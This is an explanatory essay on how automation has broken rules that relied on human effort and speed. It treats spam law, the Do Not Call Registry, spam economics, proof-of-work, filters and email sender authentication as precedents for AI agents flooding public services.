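# Spam, scalper bots and high-frequency trading as precedents for automation breaking human-scaled rules

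## What it means for a rule to depend on human speed and effort

A human-scaled rule depends on people acting slowly, one at a time and with some effort or expense, though its text usually doesn't mention this. A shop that offers a free sample to anyone who walks in relies on people not coming back forty times, and an agency that promises to read every public comment relies on most people never writing one. Such rules depend on friction, which is the time, money or effort an action requires.

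Over the past few decades, software has removed much of that friction from email, ticket and sneaker sales, stock trading, the tests websites use to check for a human visitor, and public consultations. Much of this software was simple. A bot performs online actions in place of a person by following fixed instructions, and filling in the same form a million times takes no intelligence. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions for a user with some independence, extend automation to tasks that used to need judgment or decent prose. The older cases are useful precedents because legislators, companies and regulators have already tried remedies, and enough time has passed to compare the results.

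### A sweepstakes in 1975

The effort a task takes often imposes the limit that a rule's text seems to impose. In early 1975 an association of McDonald's operators in Southern California ran a sweepstakes with cars and free groceries among the prizes. Any licensed driver over 18 could enter on a 3-by-5-inch card, and the rules set no limit on entries: "Enter as often as you wish." According to a Washington Post story that Creative Computing reprinted in *Still a Few Bugs in the System* (1976), 26 students at the California Institute of Technology spent $350 on about 20 hours of printing time on an IBM mainframe, cut the output into 1.1 million entries, and won a fifth of the prizes. At half a minute a card, writing the entries by hand would have taken more than 9,000 hours.

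The student newspaper, The California Tech (1975), printed the argument that followed. Ron Lopaty, president of the operators' association, accused the students of violating "American standards of fair play and sportsmanship" and of worsening everyone else's odds. The students replied that they had accepted a challenge as written, and under the written rules they were plainly right. But Lopaty also had a point, because the contest was fair only as long as nobody could produce entries faster than people could write them by hand. The operators honored the printed entries, then held a second drawing without them to duplicate every prize a student had won. This cost them $10,000 on top of the planned $50,000, and McDonald's promised to change its rules.

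### When filing is worth the trouble

The basic model behind all of this is a comparison. A person acts when

p × B > C

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit if it comes, and C the cost of trying. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use this model to explain surges in demand on public offices. They concede that individuals rarely calculate so neatly, because stigma and other psychological barriers also weigh on them, but argue that it often describes a whole population well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for instance, reports rose by 33%.

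Suppose a claim is worth $200 and has a 5% chance of success, for an expected benefit of $10. Writing it by hand takes two hours, which costs $30 if the claimant values an hour at $15, so it isn't worth filing. Software that drafts and files the claim for ten cents turns an expected loss of $20 into an expected gain of $9.90. It also lowers the chance of success above which a $200 claim is worth filing from 15% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

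Now suppose an office has the staff to decide 1,000 such claims a year. Each year 20,000 people have a grievance that fits the form, but only the 1,000 with a better than 15% chance file, so the office can decide every claim. Then the software arrives, and a quarter of the other 19,000 use it to file, although the form and the eligibility criteria haven't changed. The office now receives 5,750 claims and decides 1,000. If it takes them in the order they arrive, with strong and weak mixed together, it reaches only about 174 of the 1,000 strong claims in the first year, and a person who files at the end of that year joins a queue almost five years long.

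If each of the 4,750 extra claims has a 5% chance of success, about 238 of them are good, and those claimants had been giving up $200 each because finding out was too much trouble. Friction also does a poor job of separating good claims from bad ones. Someone who needs ten hours for the same form, perhaps because it is in a second language, would have needed a 75% chance of success to make it worth starting. More generally, Schmitz and colleagues argue that friction falls hardest on poorer and less digitally literate people.

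Some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that suppress demand, or keep them on purpose. Schmitz and colleagues report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions ties its benefit budgets to historical take-up. Those budgets therefore also depend on the effort it takes people to claim. Schmitz and colleagues also found that resilience in the worst-hit services they studied, including courts now receiving AI-written filings, had been "owed to friction rather than design."

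### Volume, speed and identity

It helps to separate three assumptions that software can break, because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The first assumption is that volume will stay low because few people will bother. Email spam is the clearest test, since a sender who pays almost nothing per message can profit from a tiny response rate. Mass comments on proposed regulations test the same assumption in government. Length also adds to volume, so an office that allows one submission per person will still struggle if each runs to hundreds of pages. Schmitz and colleagues therefore doubt that rate limits, which cap how many actions one account or person may take in a given time, would do much about long submissions.

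Rules that depend on human speed assume that someone can intervene in time. Stock markets have tested this assumption most severely, in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and in the runaway orders of the trading firm Knight Capital two years later. A first-come, first-served queue has a milder version of the problem. It seems fair while everyone moves at about the same pace, but once some participants are faster, it rewards whoever has the best equipment. High-frequency trading, which profits from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second, and ticket bots both exploit this.

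The third assumption is that one account means one person. Purchase limits, which set how many tickets or pairs of sneakers one buyer may have, depend on it entirely. So do consultations in which officials want to know how many people hold a view. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, test a weaker assumption, that there is a person behind the account at all. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that much ordinary commerce relies on identity without anyone noticing. States had to create it, by imposing surnames in Qin China and registering citizens in Athens, and people today need a registered identity to use the courts and many private services. They describe market institutions as "built by and for human agents," with no equivalent registration yet for artificial ones.

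Most real cases break more than one assumption. A ticket bot, for example, checks out faster than any fan and uses many accounts. The distinction still matters because different broken assumptions need different fixes. The 26 Caltech students each entered about 40,000 times under their own names, so a limit of one entry per person would have stopped them, but it would not stop a buyer with a thousand accounts. Strict identity checks would not have prevented the flash crash, because exchanges already knew who their members were.

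There may be assumptions beyond these three. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that consumer protection statutes assume a human buyer reads the disclosures before deciding, which fails when an AI agent does the buying. That looks like an assumption about attention, which doesn't fit neatly under volume, speed or identity.

### Protection without a written right

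Legal scholars noticed the problem early in connection with privacy. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that the difficulty or expense of doing something can protect people much as a law does, even where no legislature has written one. Surden distinguishes deliberate barriers, such as a landowner's fence, from latent structural constraints, which are difficulties or expenses that arise from the state of technology and happen to block conduct society doesn't want. For example, strangers rarely found the Social Security numbers in paper court files because they had to travel to the records office, request the files and read thousands of pages. Other examples are the privacy of a closed bag and the cost of copying a book before photocopiers, on which copyright law implicitly relied.

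Such barriers have one advantage over law, which is that they prevent the conduct beforehand. A driver can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but can't go faster than 100 miles per hour in a car with that top speed. The protection lasts only while the conduct remains difficult. When technology makes it easier, people lose something close to a right. Surden compares the effect to repealing a privacy statute, except that nobody voted on it.

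Surden describes this loss as sudden in some passages and as a slow erosion in others. The claims example suggests how both can be true. If the cost of filing falls gradually from $30 to $11, nobody with a 5% chance files. At $9, they all have reason to. Costs can fall for years with no visible effect on the office, then make filing worthwhile for a large group at once.

The US Supreme Court had confronted a version of the issue in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee wanted the FBI's "rap sheet," or criminal history summary, on Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organized crime. The Reporters Committee's *Out of sight, out of bounds* recounts that the FBI had released the files on three other Medicos after their deaths but refused to release Charles's. The requesters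 asked only for matters already on the public record, in which an appeals court thought any privacy interest was minimal.

The Supreme Court disagreed. In the Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Stevens wrote that there is "a vast difference" between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place. The FBI then held summaries on more than 24 million people. The Court ruled that individuals have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of this information, and that agencies may refuse all such requests about private citizens. Every justice agreed on the result, but Blackmun, joined by Brennan, objected to the blanket rule because a file might show that a candidate for Congress had a recent conviction for tax fraud.

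In this decision, the Court interpreted one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and created no general right to be hard to find. Its remedy was also unusually easy to apply because a single agency held the compilation and could refuse to release it. Once courts put their files on searchable public websites, as Surden describes, refusing one request no longer keeps the information hard to find.

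Surden's framework has a limit. A practical barrier may have blocked some conduct without anyone wanting it blocked, and Surden accepts that this is a policy question. Such barriers stop good conduct along with bad, as the 238 valid claims illustrate. Surden therefore advises against simply rebuilding the old barrier, and suggests that policymakers ask which barrier the technology lowers, what unwanted behavior that barrier had restrained, and what else could restrain it without blocking useful behavior.

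### Responses, and a test for them

Institutions have tried seven main kinds of restraint, most of which act on some term in the comparison between p × B and C.

- Prohibition adds an expected penalty to the cost. Surden cites the economist Gary Becker's model, in which the penalty counts only in proportion to the chance of detection and conviction. A $5,000 fine for a frivolous claim, with a one-in-1,000 chance of enforcement, adds just $5 to the cost, and the 5% claim above would still be worth filing.
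- Raising the cost directly, through a fee, a puzzle or an appointment in person, puts friction back.
- Identification ties accounts to people, so that a limit per person means something again.
- Filtering lowers the chance of success by discarding unwanted messages or orders before they reach anyone.
- Halting stops the whole process for long enough that people can look at it.
- Removing the reward for speed makes it pointless to arrive first. Batch processing does this by collecting requests over an interval and handling them together. A random draw does it too.
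- Liability for intermediaries puts the burden on firms in between. It works best at a chokepoint, a service that many abusers must use and few firms provide, such as card processing or access to an exchange.

A response succeeds to the extent that it reduces the harm, spares legitimate users and keeps working after abusers adapt. The third criterion is the easiest to neglect, because a new control often looks good in its first months. The McDonald's operators' second drawing did fairly well on the first two criteria, since it restored the public's chance at the prizes without burdening ordinary entrants. But it would not have discouraged students at another university from trying the same thing the next year.

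In the claims office, a filing fee of $29.90 would bring the total cost back to $30 and the threshold back to 15%. The fee should also keep working, since better software doesn't reduce it. For strong claimants, it is arguably better than losing two hours, because the office can spend the money on staff. It is worse for someone who can't spare $30, and the 238 people with good but unlikely claims would lose out again. A puzzle would be easier on that person's budget, but Schmitz and colleagues count CAPTCHAs among the kinds of friction that have already eroded. They expect measures that cut the benefit of a successful application to hold up better as software improves, though such cuts usually need legislation and also affect honest applicants.

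Evidence on the first criterion is often weaker than people assume. Schmitz and colleagues describe friction as proven, based on earlier surges in demand, but they did not measure how well the government responses in their own dataset worked. Complaints or filings may fall after a new control for other reasons, and if abusers have moved to a different channel, the count at the old one will make the control look more effective than it is.

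## Spam laws: CAN-SPAM and the Do Not Call Registry

In the 1970s and 1980s, users of computer networks dealt with unwanted messages without any law against them. Most came from people who posted ideological tirades or promoted themselves too much. Other users responded with pranks, insults and sometimes hacking, or a system administrator stepped in. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Rebecca Coyne, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes these arrangements, including those of LambdaMOO, an online community whose members petitioned for and voted on changes to its software. The National Science Foundation's network, an important part of the early internet's backbone, also barred commercial activity until 1995.

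Custom worked as long as offenders were few and cared what others thought. In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement headed "Green Card Lottery – Final One?" to more than 5,500 groups on Usenet, a system of public discussion boards. Posting to thousands of groups cost little more than posting to one, and disapproval did not deter them. In a book published the same year, they argued that users' codes of behavior had no legal force and that entrepreneurs were free to ignore them. Like the Caltech students in 1975, they relied on formal rules written without automation in mind.

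### What CAN-SPAM requires

Unsolicited commercial email grew from an estimated 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half by late 2003, when Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously. Despite its name, the Act permits spam under an opt-out system, in which a business may email anyone without permission until that person objects.

Senders must accurately identify where a message comes from and use a subject line that doesn't mislead. They must identify the message as advertising, include a valid postal address, and provide an opt-out method that works for at least 30 days. They must stop sending mail within 10 business days of an opt-out request, and they may not sell or pass on the address. Courts can triple the damages against senders who use certain methods, such as guessing addresses in bulk or opening email accounts automatically.

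An opt-out rule is human-scaled because it works only if there are few senders. If a million businesses each sent the same person one lawful advertisement a year, that person would receive about 2,700 a day. Opting out of them all, at five seconds each, would take almost four hours a day.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer of the CAN-SPAM Act. It warns businesses that each unlawful email can cost them up to $53,088. State attorneys general can seek up to $250 per message, and internet providers up to $100. Spam recipients cannot sue under the Act. According to Coyne, Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it.

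The Act also replaced most state spam law. States can no longer require senders to get consent before emailing, but they may still prohibit false or deceptive email, and their general laws on fraud, trespass and computer crime still apply. Email providers could still refuse any mail, and some were already putting most of their anti-spam effort into filters.

### Stricter laws in the states and abroad

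By the time Congress acted, 36 states had their own spam laws. Coyne reports that 26 of them let recipients sue and 22 required a label such as "ADV" at the start of the subject line so that people could filter out advertising. California and Delaware went furthest and required opt-in, so senders needed consent before the first email.

The Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress, noted that only 2% of the spam in a 2003 staff study of more than 1,000 messages carried such a label.

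The European Union required opt-in consent in a 2002 directive. The United Kingdom put the rule into force in December 2003 for email to individuals but not to companies. Australia's Spam Act 2003 and Canada's anti-spam law, in force since 2014, also require consent, but both let senders infer it from some existing relationships.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked to Britain for early evidence of how an opt-in law could affect spam. According to Brightmail, an email filtering company, spam made up 37% of British email in June 2003, 54.9% in December and 60.1% the following April. The FTC concluded that the law had made no meaningful difference to the volume of spam.

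Four months is a short trial, and the monthly figures are uneven. Most of the increase before the law took effect came in one month, when spam's share rose from 42% in August to 54% in September. Without that jump, the share rose by about 1.2 percentage points a month before the law and 1.3 after it. So opt-in had no visible effect on the total at first. But British companies may have sent only a small part of the spam that Britons received, so they could have begun asking permission without visibly changing the total.

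Early compliance with CAN-SPAM was just as poor. MX Logic, another filtering company, found that only 3% of unsolicited commercial email met the Act's requirements in March 2004. One large internet provider told the FTC that about 30% of the spam reaching its customers' inboxes that January and February claimed to offer an opt-out, but it hadn't checked whether any of these worked. Both figures cover only mail already classed as unsolicited or as spam, not newsletters that people had signed up for. They suggest that most spam came from senders who ignored the law, but they are much weaker evidence of how ordinary businesses behaved.

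### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email list

Congress also used the Act to ask the FTC to plan a national do-not-email list, hoping to repeat the success of the Do Not Call Registry, which had opened in June 2003. The agency interviewed more than 80 people, ordered seven internet providers to supply data and hired three computer scientists. In June 2004 it advised against the list, saying it would not reduce spam and might increase it.

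A list of people who don't want email is also a list of working addresses. Telemarketers could already find working phone numbers by looking in a directory or dialing in sequence. Email addresses were much harder to guess, so a verified one was worth money. The Federal Trade Commission calculated that 300 million of them would fetch $3 million even at one cent each.

Keeping the list secret would not have solved this. To find out which addresses to drop, an honest marketer would submit its mailing list and receive a shorter one back. A spammer could do the same and learn that every missing address was live. Storing the addresses as hashes, as some companies proposed, would not have helped either. A hash is a scrambled string that nobody can practically turn back into the original, but anyone who already has an address can compute its hash and check for a match, so a spammer would learn just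 as much.

The FTC also doubted that it could punish misuse. Even a large fine is a weak deterrent when spammers are rarely identified. One large provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million of them, less than 6%, to a person responsible. It found enough evidence to sue or warn 91 senders, which took an average of 133 hours of work per sender, not counting litigation. A prosecutor in Washington State needed four months and 14 legal demands for information to identify a single spammer.

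The agency therefore wanted sender authentication first, meaning technical checks that an email really comes from the domain it names.

### The Do Not Call Registry

The Do Not Call Registry worked at first because callers could be traced and most telemarketers were established businesses that wanted to stay within the law. Phone companies recorded the number each call came from so they could bill for it, and investigators could use the same records. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and almost 52 million by the end of September 2003.

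In a Harris poll released in February 2004, 57% of US adults said they had signed up for the Do Not Call Registry. Of those, 92% reported fewer telemarketing calls and 25% reported none. These are people's own recollections, but the effect is probably too large for faulty memory to explain.

Internet calling then made it cheap to call from anywhere in the world. Automatic dialers could place recorded calls, known as robocalls, to thousands of people, and callers could easily display a false number. The Federal Trade Commission's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) shows that monthly complaints about illegal robocalls rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal year 2017. Complaints then fell to about 92,000 a month in fiscal 2024 and rose to 133,000 in 2025.

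Complaints, including those about live callers, fell from 5.0 million in fiscal 2021 to 2.1 million in 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). From 2021 to 2025, the registry grew from 244 million numbers to 258.5 million, while the number of organizations consulting it fell from 12,107 to 9,725.

The FTC attributes part of the drop in complaints since 2017 to its own enforcement. Since 2003 it has filed 173 lawsuits and collected nearly $400 million, and more recently it has pursued the internet phone companies that carry illegal calls. In March 2024, however, a judge dismissed its case against one of these companies, citing Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users do.

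The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, has fought robocalls by controlling access to the phone network. It has required most providers to authenticate callers' numbers since 2021 and has removed more than 1,300 noncompliant companies from a database, which effectively disconnects them from US networks. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

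Complaints are a poor measure of how well these measures work. All the major phone companies now offer some form of call blocking, and people are unlikely to complain about blocked calls, however many are made. YouMail, which sells protection against robocalls, published a count in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) that works out to about 140 million a day. Some of those calls are lawful, because the ban is on sales calls. Still, if people complained in June at the 2025 rate, they filed about one complaint for every 32,000 robocalls.

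### Was the law to blame?

Spam is still nearly half of all email, an estimated 160 billion messages a day. Coyne attributes this to a political failure and argues that many people have wrongly concluded that nobody could ever have governed the internet. Congress chose an opt-out rule, denied recipients the right to sue, and overrode the states while they were still trying different remedies. It did so partly to spare advertisers from complying with many different laws. Senator Ron Wyden, one of CAN-SPAM's main sponsors, argued that separate state laws made no sense for a medium without borders.

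Coyne points out that Congress had been stricter before. It banned unsolicited faxes in 1991, and courts upheld the ban because fax advertisers were shifting their costs onto recipients.

However, many of those the FTC consulted thought that the worst spammers would ignore any law Congress passed, because they were anonymous, sometimes abroad, and already breaking the law. In the FTC's 2003 staff study, 84.5% of the spam was deceptive on its face or advertised an illegitimate product or service, and fraud was illegal long before CAN-SPAM.

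There is strong evidence that anonymity made spammers hard to pursue. A Virginia prosecutor told the FTC that "finding the person is the trick," and the agency agreed that it had legal grounds to sue. The claim about foreign spammers is harder to check. AOL saw a 10% increase in spam from overseas, but the FTC found no reliable figures on how much spam came from abroad, because senders so often hid its origin.

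The objection to the federal override of state laws seems to be the weakest part of Coyne's case against CAN-SPAM. States were free to experiment while spam went from 7% of email to more than half, and their labels failed before Congress intervened. Even after 2003 they could act against deceptive email, which was most of the problem. That exception has limits, though. Some recipients who could not sue under CAN-SPAM turned to state law, and the legal blog Inside Privacy describes a Michigan case in which a court held that the federal Act blocked the suit. Coyne doesn't claim that the states would have stopped spam, and nobody can now find out how much state opt-in laws, backed by private lawsuits, would have reduced it.

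Telephone law is a better test, because it has several of the features that Coyne says CAN-SPAM lacks. A company needs written permission before making a sales robocall, so the rule is opt-in. People who receive illegal robocalls can sue. The main federal statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, also leaves stricter state laws in place, according to CompliancePoint's *Beyond CAN-SPAM*. Illegal calls surged anyway once they became cheap and hard to trace.

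This makes it unlikely that opt-in and private lawsuits alone would have stopped most spam. But the Do Not Call Registry did work while investigators could identify callers, which supports Coyne's broader claim that communications networks aren't inherently ungovernable. Email's designers didn't build in a reliable way to identify senders, but engineers could add one later. Opt-in would probably have made the most difference to email from identifiable businesses, the kind that obeyed the Do Not Call list, but CAN-SPAM let them email people without getting their consent first.

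### The parallel with state AI laws

Coyne wrote partly to warn against repeating this history with AI. States have been passing AI laws, for example on algorithmic discrimination in hiring and health care. Companies including OpenAI have objected to a "patchwork" in much the same terms as the email advertisers did. Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI laws through Congress. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which makes states' eligibility for federal broadband grants depend on repealing AI laws that the administration considers too onerous.

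Overriding state laws would arguably do more harm with AI than with spam. State spam laws struggled largely because the senders were hard to find. The companies that develop large AI models, and the employers and hospitals that use them, are mostly easy to find, so state laws have a better chance of changing what they do. Anonymous people who misuse AI would be hard to reach under state law, as spammers were, with or without an override.

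Congress has not passed a federal override of state AI laws so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at an override since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

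## How email spam was contained: filters, sender checks and payments

CAN-SPAM did little to change the economics of spam. In the comparison between p × B and C, p is the chance that a recipient buys something, and for years nobody outside the business knew how small it could be. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) reported what they believed was the first large measurement of p.

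### What a spam message earns

The researchers studied spam sales through Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators sent orders through relay machines to worker machines, which sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the relays and rewrote the links in messages passing through them, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy collected no card details, so the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a "sale".

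Over 26 days the workers sent almost 350 million pharmacy messages. Receiving mail servers accepted about 83 million of them. 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, nearly always a male-enhancement product. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

That makes p about one in 12 million and B about $98, so each message brought in roughly 0.0008 cents. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded that revenue. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would pay about 11 cents a year at that rate.

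This campaign would have lost money even at the going price for sending spam, reportedly just under $80 per million messages. The bill would have been above $25,000, or roughly ten times the sales. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, on other people's computers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign probably took in about $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small sample. But their estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a thousand for this campaign to make a profit with a one-cent charge on each message.

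Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) puts the annual cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, and the worldwide gross revenue of spammers and their advertisers at about $200 million. The ratio is about 100 to 1, although it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. In a working paper from the same year, Reiley and Rao calculated that the ratio for car theft is a third as high.

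### Why charging senders failed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, promoted email "stamps" as a remedy for spam. A charge of a penny or less per message would hardly trouble people who send a few emails a day, but it would ruin someone sending millions (Taipei Times, 2004). Critics worried that postage would make email less useful as a cheap way for anyone to reach the public.

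A one-cent charge on email would be hard to collect. In *How much money is there in e-postage?* (2005), John Levine, who writes on email policy, estimated what it would raise. Levine assumed that of 100 billion messages a day, 80 billion were spam that would never pay and 10 billion came from correspondents whom the recipient already accepted. The other 10 billion would carry one-cent stamps worth $100 million. Levine guessed that email providers would demand most of this for accepting the mail, leaving the stamp bank a 10% commission, or $10 million a day. If the bank also had to check the spam for forged or reused stamps, it would have about a hundredth of a cent for each of 90 billion checks, and every mistake would cost somebody money.

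Computing is cheaper now, so that sum is no longer decisive. Hijacked computers are a more lasting problem, because spammers could use them to spend the owners' stamps. In a July 2026 mailing-list post, *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, Levine still called postage a "superficially appealing" bad idea and said little had changed since 2003 except the size of the numbers.

In 2006 AOL adopted a service from Goodmail that charged approved senders between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message for guaranteed delivery and a mark of legitimacy, according to BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006). Nearly 60 organizations and individuals objected, including Oxfam America and the political group MoveOn. The digital rights group EFF argued that charities and bowling leagues with mailing lists would end up paying to reach people who had asked to hear from them.

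According to Seltzer (2007), in *Goodmail, One Year Later*, qualified senders paid a fee to bypass AOL's usual filters, and everyone else's mail went through them as before. Spammers paid Goodmail nothing. Levine (2006), in *How Bad is Goodmail?*, thought some of the alarm was overblown but found it implausible that the service had anything to do with stopping spam. Goodmail closed in 2011.

#### Paying with computing time

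Another approach makes senders spend computing time instead of money. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, an approach now called proof-of-work. The best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a changing number, runs them through a hash function, and repeats with a new number until the result begins with enough zeros. If the receiver requires 20 binary zeros, the sender needs about a million attempts on average, while the receiver can check the answer in one. Because the puzzle includes the address and date, a spammer can't reuse one solution for a whole mailing list.

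Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle for each email would have to be to deter spammers. They first supposed that spammers buy their own machines, at a total cost of about $1 per machine per day, and want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents a message, so each machine would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. The puzzle would therefore have to take at least 43 seconds, which limits a machine to about 2,000 messages a day.

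Storm's figures suggest that this was too pessimistic, at least for pharmacy spam. If each message earns 0.0008 cents, a machine that costs $1 a day must send about 128,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that takes 0.7 seconds per message would keep it below that number, and no ordinary user would notice the delay.

But Storm's operators didn't buy their machines, which is the main basis of the case against proof-of-work. Laurie and Clayton also supposed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, a plausible number given that one virus in early 2004 had infected between half a million and a million. The world then received about 47 billion spam messages and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. An average computer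 sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

Many people also send their mail in bursts. Logs from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider showed that a limit this strict, applied hourly, would hinder 13% of legitimate users. Proof-of-work fails here because spammers can solve the puzzles on hijacked computers, which could run all night without their owners noticing, while honest senders have to use their own.

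Back replied that a system could require proof-of-work only for first contact between strangers, rather than for every message. Back was using Hashcash as an optional mark that kept good mail from being filtered by mistake. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that such schemes might change the numbers, but said that they added a lot of complexity and that the paper was meant to test proof-of-work alone.

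Liu and Camp gave a more developed reply in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), which proposed varying the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's record. In one of their designs, an unknown address gets a 350-second puzzle for each of its first 14 messages, or about 80 minutes in all. If none of those messages looks like spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds, but it returns to 350 seconds after one detected spam message. They argued that new addresses deserve suspicion because industry data showed that more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious.

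This answers the original objection, since most honest senders would face only short puzzles. However, the design depends on a filter that catches 98% or 99% of spam and wrongly flags about 1% of good mail. At that rate, someone sending 60 legitimate messages a day has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, which would bring back the six-minute puzzles. And a provider with such an accurate filter can simply block the spam, so the puzzle adds little. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed imposing puzzles only on suspected spam, which raises the same question of what the puzzle adds to the filter.

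Levine reported on CircleID that Dwork, who co-invented proof-of-work, agreed that hijacked computers made it unusable for email. Liu conceded in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that the technique had not been widely adopted and that spam filtering and blocking services dominated the market.

### Filters and shared reputation

Paul Graham's 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* popularized Bayesian filters, which learn from examples how common each word is in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and "pills" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 5 of the others. The odds that a new message containing "pills" is spam are then 100 to 5, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

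Now suppose the message also mentions "Tuesday," which appears in 10 of the spam messages and 50 of the others. The word is five times as common in wanted mail, so the filter divides the odds of spam by five, which lowers them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the filter diverts only messages above 90%, this one reaches the inbox. A real filter combines many more clues, usually treating them as independent for simplicity, and updates its counts whenever the user corrects it.

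Spammers adapted by misspelling words and adding innocent text. Storm's software generated a different version of the message for each recipient. Spammers also sent more, because when sending is almost free, they can offset a filter that stops 99 messages in 100 by sending 100 times as many. Filters may well therefore increase network traffic even as they reduce the spam that reaches readers. Kanich and colleagues concluded that years of innovation on both sides had changed how spammers worked without much changing the problem.

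Providers also pooled information about senders. If one network reports that an internet address is sending spam, others can refuse mail from that address before reading any of it. Early blocklists were simple and sometimes blocked senders because of spam from others on the same network. Later systems updated automatically and scored each sender on its history. Large providers have an advantage because they can see the same message arriving in thousands of mailboxes at once.

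During the Storm experiment, one shared blocklist held between 4 and 6 million addresses. Most receiving domains accepted less spam from a worker bot once it was on the list. Some of that drop may have come from other defenses learning at the same time. Many small domains appeared to have no effective protection, and together they gave spammers a sizable audience.

### Checking who sent a message

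Blocking by internet address works poorly when spammers can switch to another hijacked computer. A domain name, such as a bank's or a shop's, is a better basis for a sender's reputation, but email's original design let anyone write any domain in the "From" line. The FTC said in 2004 that sender authentication should come before a do-not-email list. Engineers built sender authentication in three parts, which work as follows for a message with bank.example in its "From" line.

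1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. The bank publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the message's return address, which readers rarely see, and checks whether the server that is connecting to it appears on that domain's list.
2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The bank's server signs each message with a secret key and the bank publishes a matching public key. The receiver uses the public key to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
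3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to what the reader sees. At least one of them must have passed for the same domain that appears in the "From" line. If neither did, the receiver consults the bank's published policy, which may ask it to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

DMARC is needed because a thief can pass SPF by using a domain they control. The thief sends from thief.example, whose SPF list includes the thief's server, and writes bank.example in the "From" line. SPF passes for thief.example, but DMARC fails because the two domains don't match.

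A dishonest sender can still pass all of these checks. The thief can register bank-alerts.example and set up all three records correctly. But authentication makes a domain answerable for its own mail, so the domain keeps whatever reputation it earns and its owner has a reason to protect a good one. Proposals for signed identities for AI agents are based on the same idea.

For years many senders didn't set up sender checks, since their mail arrived anyway. In February 2024 Google began requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use three of them: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click, act on those requests within two days, and keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules that same month without publishing a daily threshold. In May 2025 Microsoft began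 requiring all three checks of domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com. Google started rejecting more noncompliant mail that November.

These rules are stricter than CAN-SPAM, the law Congress passed, which gives senders longer to process an opt-out and sets no limit on complaints. Under Google's rule, 15 complaints per 5,000 delivered messages are enough for a violation. This limit comes close to requiring consent, because people who never asked for a newsletter are the most likely to report it. Email providers can also enforce their rules without an investigator or a court.

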